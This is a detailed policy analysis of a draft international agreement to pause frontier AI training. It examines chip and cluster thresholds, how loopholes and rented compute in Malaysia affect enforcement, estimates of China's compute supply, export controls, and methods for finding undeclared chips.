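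### What counts as an AI chip and a cluster

Article II defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI work, such as GPUs, TPUs and NPUs (the AI processors found in many phones and laptops). The term may also include other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues leave a more precise definition to an annex because no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They rely instead on total capacity, so a group of chips is covered if it exceeds the limit and could be set up to train or run AI.

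The draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It scores a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that does 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second gets the same score. Some newer chips are especially fast at very low bit lengths, so their scores would differ by bit length. The draft doesn't specify which score to use, so NVIDIA and a regulator could disagree about how many H100s a new chip is worth. Using the highest score would be the cautious choice.

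A *covered chip cluster* has more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together.

Links between chips matter because chips that train a model together keep exchanging results. If chips were counted separately in each building, an owner could stay under the chip threshold by putting 15 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and joining them with fibre. The link-speed threshold of 25 gigabits a second is above ordinary internet connections outside data centres, so households are unlikely to reach it. The definition also covers chips that work together over slower links, which will matter more if researchers find ways to train with less communication.

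Chips have to hold the model and many intermediate results in memory during training, so a memory limit restricts how large a model a small group of chips can train. Scher and colleagues included the limit to prevent *distributed training*, in which a developer spreads one run over many small groups, each below the capacity limit. An earlier version of the definitions, If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, had the capacity and link tests but no memory limit. *The Closing Window* also suggests a memory limit as a response to distributed training, and a lower cluster limit if that isn't enough.

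The memory limit makes the draft stricter for newer chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the limit although their computing capacity is only ten H100-equivalents. Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that memory and links affect what a cluster can train, but consider them too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause. The draft is consistent with that advice because it uses FLOP for the ban on training, and memory and links only to decide which chips need monitoring.

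The definition of a covered cluster, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, is too broad. Read literally, it covers 17 H100s that belong to 17 strangers in 17 cities. Article V shows that this isn't the intention, because it lets small groups of chips stay outside monitored facilities if nobody combines them. Deleting "any set of AI chips or" would solve the problem.

### How the chip limit supports the training limit

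The cluster limit is meant to make the training ban hard to break with unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat has 16 H100s, trains in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) and reaches 50% of peak speed. Each chip then does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and all 16 together do 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. These assumptions rightly favour the cheat, who would need five years to reach 10²⁴ with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

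The table uses their assumptions for clusters of other sizes. The last column is based on their judgement of how hard it would be for governments to find the chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Uncertain |
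| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Not attempted |

A limit of 100 H100s would be easier to enforce, but an owner just below it could break the training ban in four months. Under a limit of 16, that would take two years, during which somebody might notice or report the run. The lower limit would still leave out nearly all individuals, since very few own 16 H100s.

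Better training methods weaken this protection. *The Closing Window* gives estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to sixty each year. At the threefold rate, a year from now 16 H100s could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in eight months instead of two years. To bring the time back to two years, the government would have to cut the cluster limit to a third, from 16 chips to about five. It would also have to cut the training limit to a third.

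| Time since the start | Yearly improvement in methods | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model | Cluster limit that restores two years | Matching training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 years | 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 8 months | about 5 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 years | 3-fold | 81 days | fewer than 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1 year | 60-fold | 12 days | about a quarter of one | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |
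| 2 years | 60-fold | 5 hours | 0.004 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At the sixtyfold rate, the scheme fails within a year. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a limit of a quarter of an H100 would equal roughly one to three home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Even the cut to five chips would be awkward, because a standard server has eight H100s and the limit would then cover any small company that owns one.

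The sixtyfold figure applies when companies are free to do research with enormous amounts of compute. The draft would restrict that research, so progress would presumably be much slower, but it may still come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An invention like that would shorten the two years to just over three months, and it might arrive between two reviews of the limits.

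On the other hand, the limits don't have to fall from the first day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a much weaker model than Grok 4, and the world has lived with Grok 4 since 2025. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute, so if methods improve threefold a year, it will be 5.7 years before a 10²⁴ FLOP run can match it (3^5.7 ≈ 500). If they improve sixtyfold a year, it will be a year and a half. The low starting point therefore leaves some time before the limits have to fall, but how much depends on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

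Anyone who changes the training limit also has to recalculate the cluster limit. If a pause banned only training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 H100s would need a thousand years to reach that threshold. The cluster limit could then rise to 8,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of that size would still need two years to reach it. The higher limit would exempt almost every university and small company, and governments would have far fewer sites to find. Keeping the draft's 16-chip limit in a milder pause would impose most of the strict version's burden for very little extra safety.

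### Five cases

The draft's clauses work well for the companies they were written for and less well for borderline cases. The table shows what five chip owners would have to do under the draft.

| Case | Does the draft cover it? | Main clauses | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft data centre serving customers | Yes | V and VII | Register the chips and accept monitoring |
| NVIDIA shipment | Yes | V.6 and VI | Give notice, get approval and allow tracking |
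| University cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | V, and IV.2 for training | Move to a monitored site; get approval for larger runs |
| Gaming-card retailer | Yes, apparently by accident | II.12, II.16 and V.6 | The same as NVIDIA's, if read literally |
| Military computer | Yes, if above the cluster limit | V and VII.5 | Register the chips and accept adapted checks |

Microsoft's data centre is far above the cluster limit, so its chips must be registered and monitored even if they are used only to answer customers' questions. Article IV covers training, so it doesn't apply until a customer fine-tunes a model. A thousand H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about three hours, so even a modest fine-tuning job could need approval. The American government would have to report the job before it started, but the draft doesn't say who must tell the government. A national law could require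 the customer, who knows what the job is, to apply for approval, and forbid Microsoft, which controls the chips, from starting the job without an approval number.

Articles IV and VII also conflict. Article IV exempts runs below 10²² FLOP from oversight, but under Article VII inspectors continuously check what all the chips in a monitored data centre are doing. Inspectors can't know that a run is small without looking at it, so the exemption should cover approval and reporting but not monitoring.

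Suppose NVIDIA sends 100 B300s from Taiwan to an Oracle data centre in Texas. Article V requires 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body. Under Article VI, sales between member countries should normally be approved and sales to other countries normally refused. But the clause reads "No Party sells or transfers AI chips", and a party is a country, so it doesn't cover a sale by NVIDIA. Article VI needs to add "any entity within its jurisdiction", as Article IV does.

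Under Article VI, monitors track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, but Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside such clusters. A small company could therefore keep the chips it has but would have no clear right to put a new one in its own office.

MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, so many universities would be close to the threshold. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are just within the limit, but two with H200s exceed it because of their memory. Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid registration. The draft also counts chips regardless of who owns them. If three departments each kept one eight-chip server in the same building, they would have a covered cluster, but none would own all of it or have a clear duty to declare it. A national law could make the building's operator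 responsible.

Article IV can still cover a university below the cluster limit. If a doctoral student trains a model on 16 H100s for ten days, the run passes 10²² FLOP. It then needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and may use only methods from an approved list. These requirements would be unusually heavy for a thesis. The list would also deliberately exclude the new methods that machine-learning researchers most want to test, because new methods undermine the limits. The draft therefore regulates academic research as well as big companies.

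The draft's definitions would cover some shops that sell gaming cards, though this is clearly unintended. The draft says nobody would reach 16 H100-equivalents by accident with a few old consoles, which is true of a household. But Article II names GPUs as AI chips, and a gaming card is a GPU. If one H100 has the capacity of 3 to 10 gaming cards, a shop reaches the limit with 48 to 160 cards. If each card has 32 GB of memory, 41 are enough. Because the cards are in the same place, the stockroom is a covered cluster, even if every card is still in its box.

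Article V also requires notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips". Taken literally, this would make someone buying a single graphics card wait 14 days for approval from an international body. The annex would need to exempt ordinary retail sales, but not all sales of gaming cards, because a buyer could collect thousands of them. A better rule would exempt single sales and require shops to report any customer who buys more than, say, one H100-equivalent in a year. The notes to Article V already mention monitoring sales above that size.

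Military computers are treated differently but are not exempt. Article II lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, which would include machines for simulating nuclear weapons. Under Article VII, sensitive sites may have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The register in Article V would still list the location, type and, where available, serial number of every chip in a covered cluster. The technical body passes all its information to the United States and China, so China would learn where the US military's AI computers are.

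Few defence ministries would agree to have their data centres tracked, and *The Closing Window* expects some governments to refuse. But if military data centres were fully exempt, any government could use one for a secret training run. The agreement could let countries declare the total capacity of their military chips without giving exact locations, but rivals would then have to trust a number they can't check. An army is also unlikely to obey Article VII's rule on switching off unverified chips if those chips run its air defences, so a realistic agreement would have to set out in advance what happens when it refuses.

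### Exemptions

Article IV lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Exempt runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft gives no test for what is safe, and an exemption based on purpose is easy to apply too broadly. Because doctors ask about many subjects, a company could train a general language model on subjects from chemistry to law and call it a medical assistant.

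The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose under EU rules if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A large model that only predicts the weather is therefore excluded without needing an exemption. For a pause, a test based on what a model generates is better than one based on its purpose because an inspector can check the output. The test isn't sufficient by itself, since a model that designs proteins could be dangerous even if it can't generate language, images or video. A drafter could use it to decide which applications get quick approval.

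The EU's research exemption would be a worse template for a pause. The EU defines general-purpose models to exclude those that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This suits a law about products, but in a pause it would exempt the training runs the pause is meant to stop, because every frontier model is a research model until its release.

### Who may change a limit

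Because the right limits depend on training methods, someone must be able to lower them quickly. Under Article III, the director of the technical body can change the training limits and the cluster limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. Amendments to the articles also need both countries' agreement, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

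The draft is unclear about whether ordinary changes need the council's approval before they take effect. Article III has the technical body *propose* them, which suggests that they do, but Article XIV lets it *make* them, subject to a veto. If the council is slow to respond, the old limit applies under Article III and the new one under Article XIV. The draft also doesn't say whether the director may renew an emergency order after 30 days. A director could use this gap to keep a limit in force after one of the two governments had rejected it.

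The technical body also needs a way to choose the new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the limit when a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. For example, if a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP produced a model as good as one that used to take 10²⁴, the limit would fall to about a third of its previous level. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise. Article XIII of the draft provides for similar tests on legally trained models. These tests would miss a better method that a developer kept secret, so the limits would probably fall later than they should.

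European experience suggests that political pressure often pushes thresholds up. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP as the lower limit for general-purpose models but settled on 10²³ (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). It can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany wanted that threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. A higher threshold may be sensible for the AI Act, since it would reserve the heaviest duties for the most advanced models. In a pause, the same pressure would further weaken limits that already become less effective as methods improve.

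The veto makes this worse because, if the United States and China disagree, the old thresholds stay in force while methods improve. The agreement could instead include a yearly cut to the thresholds that applies unless both governments vote to suspend it, so that a disagreement would leave the stricter thresholds in place.

If the cluster limit were cut to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years, and could not fall much further. Under the milder ban at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a cluster limit of 8,000 H100-equivalents, the limit would take about eight years to fall to one.

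## Covering chips and companies in several countries

An American law that bound every developer, data centre and chip seller in the United States would not stop ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from training a model on NVIDIA chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. An American company designed those chips and a Taiwanese company made them, but the data centre is in Malaysia and its tenant has its head office in Beijing.

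The US government can attach conditions to chip exports, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore has few tools against a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A pause would need US domestic law for chips in Virginia, export law for chips in Johor, Malaysia, and China's consent for chips in China.

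### How much compute China has

Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Estimates that add smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are much higher. In April 2026, two analysts made separate estimates for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* One added up shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and rentals, and got 2.7 million. The other estimated how much computing Chinese users need, and got 2.8 million.

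The match depends on the second analyst's assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. ChinaTalk gives a plausible range of 10% to 30%. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The Institute for Progress later estimated China's supply at 4.6 million H100s, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. A newer model from ChinaTalk implies a higher total of at least 6 million, because it estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100s in large clusters abroad and that all rented compute makes up a fifth of China's supply.

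| Estimate | Date | What it includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, except smuggled ones | About 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | April 2026 | Chinese production, imports, smuggled and rented chips | 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | Chips needed for the work that Chinese users want done | 2.8 million |
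| Institute for Progress | 2026 | Chinese production, imports, smuggled and rented chips | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, newer model | November 2026 | The same, including rented chips | At least 6 million |

If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it reached about 50 million. China can use roughly a tenth of that stock, and American companies own most of the rest. Other countries hold few chips, though *The Closing Window* notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

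Estimates of the American lead over China range from threefold to 16-fold because they measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones, without adjusting for the greater power of the American chips. The Institute for Progress gives the United States a 16-fold lead in training compute. This ratio can't be based on the institute's own figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China, because the United States would then have 74 million, more than the whole world has. The ratio presumably leaves out some of the compute that China rents or smuggles.

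### China's own chips and the smuggled ones

China is far from replacing American chips with its own. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that, even under generous assumptions, the yearly output of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, provides only 5% of the computing power of NVIDIA's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates less than 4% for 2026, which it attributes to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and that the chips perform worse.

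In the CFR projection, Huawei's output grows from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, even as the percentages fall. Huawei may also improve faster than expected. The Institute for Progress wrote that Huawei planned no chip to match NVIDIA's H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei has since brought a new training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

Huawei's total output matters more for a pause than its output relative to NVIDIA's. If the trend held, chip makers added about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If NVIDIA made at most three quarters of them, Huawei made at most about 900,000. That would be enough for five training runs of Grok 4's size at once, and no foreign government could switch those chips off.

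Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, which it denies. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips over two years. ChinaTalk gives a figure of at least $7.5 billion, and that would buy about 240,000 H100s at 2025 prices. It isn't known how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, went to China.

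Enforcement in this case was slow. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. A two-year pause could end before a similar case led to a blacklisting.

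### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips if they can rent them abroad. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used them remotely, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

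The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the US government may have left this rental route open on purpose. Rentals let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American suppliers, and could be restricted later.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote data centres supply about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Loizos in *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The institute expects this share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk estimates the share at a fifth, but at a third if it counts only compute that could train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI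 tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was written to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

In 90 days, 760 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. That is more than twice the MIRI draft's training limit, but less than 0.5% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The threshold would therefore be low enough to enforce a pause at today's frontier, but too high to enforce the MIRI draft's limit.

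Several clauses would be useful in a pause:

- Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't split a large rental between them.
- Chips already abroad need a new authorisation if their use changes, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even an operator that didn't import them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres run by American companies abroad get no exception.
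- A supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

However, the rule applies only to certain customers, whereas a pause would restrict large training runs by any customer. An American or French company could rent 200,000 chips in Johor and train a model larger than Grok 4 without breaking this rule. To use the rule for a pause, BIS would have to extend the licence requirement to all customers and add a condition on the size of training runs.

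### What happened after the rule

NVIDIA reacted within days by telling Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story that CNA published as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It wasn't clear whether the halt was temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported that NVIDIA was checking whether its partners in the region met the American requirements. Existing providers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, but an executive at a cloud company complained that nobody knew how to apply for one.

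Banks also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a Singapore company that planned to serve ByteDance. This suggests that a pause could reach data-centre builders through NVIDIA and the builders' lenders before inspections began. But halting shipments doesn't stop the chips already running in Johor. Chinese companies also had warning of the rule, and The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that they were trying to secure overseas capacity before it came out. Announcing a pause months in advance would probably cause a similar rush.

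The rule will slow China's growth in compute but won't stop it. The Institute for Progress had expected rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If the rule ended every rental, China's total in 2027 would be 6 million instead of 8.8 million, still about 30% more than in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of rented compute the rule stops, China's supply for frontier work is delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require stopping about half of the rented compute.

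The rule may stop less than that, because rentals used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses what people see in an app, need no licence. The company with the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. A BIS official can't easily tell from outside whether that customer is using the chips to recommend videos or to train a model. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule.

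Stopping Chinese companies from renting NVIDIA chips abroad could make a later pause harder to inspect. NVIDIA chips in Johor are subject to American export law, and an inspector could visit them with Malaysia's permission. If Chinese companies replace them with Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, only China can let the inspector in. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and promote remote access instead, because this keeps chips in a few large data centres. A licence that required Chinese tenants to accept monitoring would preserve that advantage, but the US government would have to grant such licences and the Chinese government would have to tolerate the monitoring.

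### Which government controls what

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States could each stop part of the supply of new chips.

| Government | What its companies control | What it couldn't stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, most large data centres, Micron's memory, technology used in foreign plants | Training on chips inside China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's advanced processors and packaging | Training on installed chips |
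| South Korea | SK Hynix's and Samsung's memory | Training on installed chips, production of chips without such memory |
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines and their servicing | Production on existing machines, at least for a while |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings for chipmaking and the machines that apply them | Training on installed chips |

Chip makers use up chemical coatings as they work, so withholding Japan's coatings would reduce production sooner than withholding ASML's new machines. Japan tightened controls on exports of such chemicals to South Korea in 2019 during a political dispute, and Korean chip makers had to look for other suppliers.

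The United States can also act through the other four. Its *foreign direct product rule* applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, Washington extended the rule to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The November rule still covers AI chips worldwide, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. A Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk says TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi.

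Congress has been slower. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it hadn't become law when BIS issued its rule. Amodei's three bills, AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH, weren't law either. The Korea Times reported in November that senators were considering proposals on licence reviews, chip tracking and the alignment of allies' restrictions, which are the subjects of the three bills respectively. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Chip Security would be the most useful of the three for a pause, because inspectors could use chips' location reports even if they were collected for another purpose.

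### Taiwan and countries outside an agreement

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state. If that dispute kept monitors out of TSMC's plants, which make most of the world's advanced processors, the MIRI draft's rule on unmonitored plants would shut them down.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades under agreements that involve the United States, although Taiwan isn't a member of the agency. A compute agreement could use a similar arrangement, in which China accepts the inspectors' findings without recognising Taiwan's government. Taiwan would probably accept inspectors from other countries more readily than Chinese ones, because Chinese inspectors could learn TSMC's methods and the layout of its plants.

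Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which they expect nearly every country to join. It would refuse most chip sales to countries outside the agreement and control exports of chipmaking inputs to them. It would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country refused to join and developed dangerous AI, the coalition could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project.

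This is plausible for a country that buys all its chips, since it would lose its supply. It is less plausible for a country that already has 100,000 chips, because those would keep working after new sales stopped. In that case, the coalition would have to decide whether it was willing to use force, perhaps against an ally or a nuclear power.

### Finding undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, public information, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. How well each method works depends on the size of the cluster. The table assumes 1.4 kilowatts and about $31,000 per H100. The last column lists the evidence likely to be most useful for finding each cluster, given its power use and price.

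| H100s | Power | Cost | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | $3.1 billion | Satellite images and grid connections |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | $310 million | Grid connections and sales records |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $31 million | Sales records, then electricity bills |
| 100 | 140 kW | $3.1 million | Sales records and whistleblowers |
| 16 | 22 kW | $500,000 | Whistleblowers, mostly |

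Clusters become hard to detect at some size between 100 and 1,000 chips. A thousand H100s use as much electricity as about 1,100 American homes. A utility would notice that much use in an ordinary office building, but perhaps not in a factory. A hundred H100s use as much as about 110 homes and could fit in the basement of many businesses. These limits are rough. Newer chips also do more work with the same power, so a cluster that is equally hard to find gets more capable each year.

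Whether this matters depends on the training limit. A thousand H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, or 12 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 50%. Matching Grok 4 would take them about 40 years at the slower rate or 16 at the faster one. Under a limit at Grok 4's level, inspectors would mostly have to find clusters of 8,000 or more chips, which draw at least 11 MW. Smaller clusters would matter only if somebody combined many of them.

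A government can hide chips better than a company can. It can falsify electricity records, put chips in a military base, and buy a stockpile before the agreement starts. Smuggled chips are even harder to find because nobody has proper sales records for them. The American government has reportedly put hidden trackers in some shipments, but these can't help find chips sold before the trackers existed.

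### How governments could lose the ability to act

Peter Barnett of MIRI wrote *The Closing Window* about a government that doesn't want to restrain AI today but might later. He lists 15 ways it could lose that option and rates how hard each loss would be to reverse.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Operators learn to evade monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Better methods cut the compute needed for dangerous AI |
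| AI companies gain political influence | Governments lose track of chip production | New kinds of AI, or longer use of existing models, make training limits ineffective |
| States refuse international inspections | Developers learn to train across many small clusters | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| States lack the will to enforce an agreement | Restrictions on research fail | Such a model leaks or its developer releases it |
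| | Society comes to depend on AI | An AI system that can spread by itself escapes or gets released |
| | Political power spreads to more countries | |

A government can search for lost hardware, though doing so would be very damaging politically, but it can't make researchers forget a method. It also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted a model, because training makes many copies on many chips, and the parameters of even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. If a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to watch even small clusters and check what people used them for.

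Losing track of chips also makes the other problems worse. If a better method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, it matters far more when 500,000 chips are untracked than when 5,000 are. Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, so he recommends acting early.

His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and he shares MIRI's view that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks that unlikely will put less value on keeping the option of a pause open. But the measures he recommends are modest compared with a pause, and they would also be useful in milder regulation. Governments would track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for monitoring tools, require developers to report capabilities, and exchange information about data centres with China.

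### Acting alone or waiting for an agreement

The United States could begin a pause alone, or wait until China agreed to one. If it acted first, its pause would immediately cover most of the world's frontier training. Chinese developers would also have less to copy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that they depend on American chips, so a pause that also kept those chips from reaching them would slow them further.

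Waiting also has no clear end point. Amodei would limit a slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead over China, and wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and no one had a clear answer. She expects the argument for getting further ahead first to become a permanent reason not to regulate. Meanwhile, the stock of chips grows and methods improve, and Barnett considers improvements in methods almost impossible to reverse.

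The case for waiting is that a pause by one country soon stops working. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt as soon as possible, think the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. Under a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

America's lead in total compute wouldn't prevent this. CSIS argues that China needs only to bring enough chips together for one developer, and that it already has enough to match leading American training runs. ChinaTalk's figures support that argument, implying that China can use about 3.6 million H100-equivalents for frontier work. If the November rule stopped every rental, 2.4 million would remain, enough for 15 simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size.

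Acting alone is therefore better for a pause of up to about six months, and for the tracking and monitoring that a longer pause would need anyway. If the United States paused for longer without China, it would probably lose its lead and still not stop the training. It could instead pause alone for six months and offer to continue if China also stopped large training runs and admitted inspectors. China would need some reason to believe the offer, so outsiders would have to be able to check the American pause too.

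Export controls make a pause across several countries harder in one respect. China has already complained that the November rule goes against what its leader and the US president had agreed, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026). A freeze on hardware would also hold China at roughly a tenth of the world's compute, so China would probably want something in return. The US can now grant or refuse access to the chips in Johor, so it could offer China monitored access to them for running approved models.
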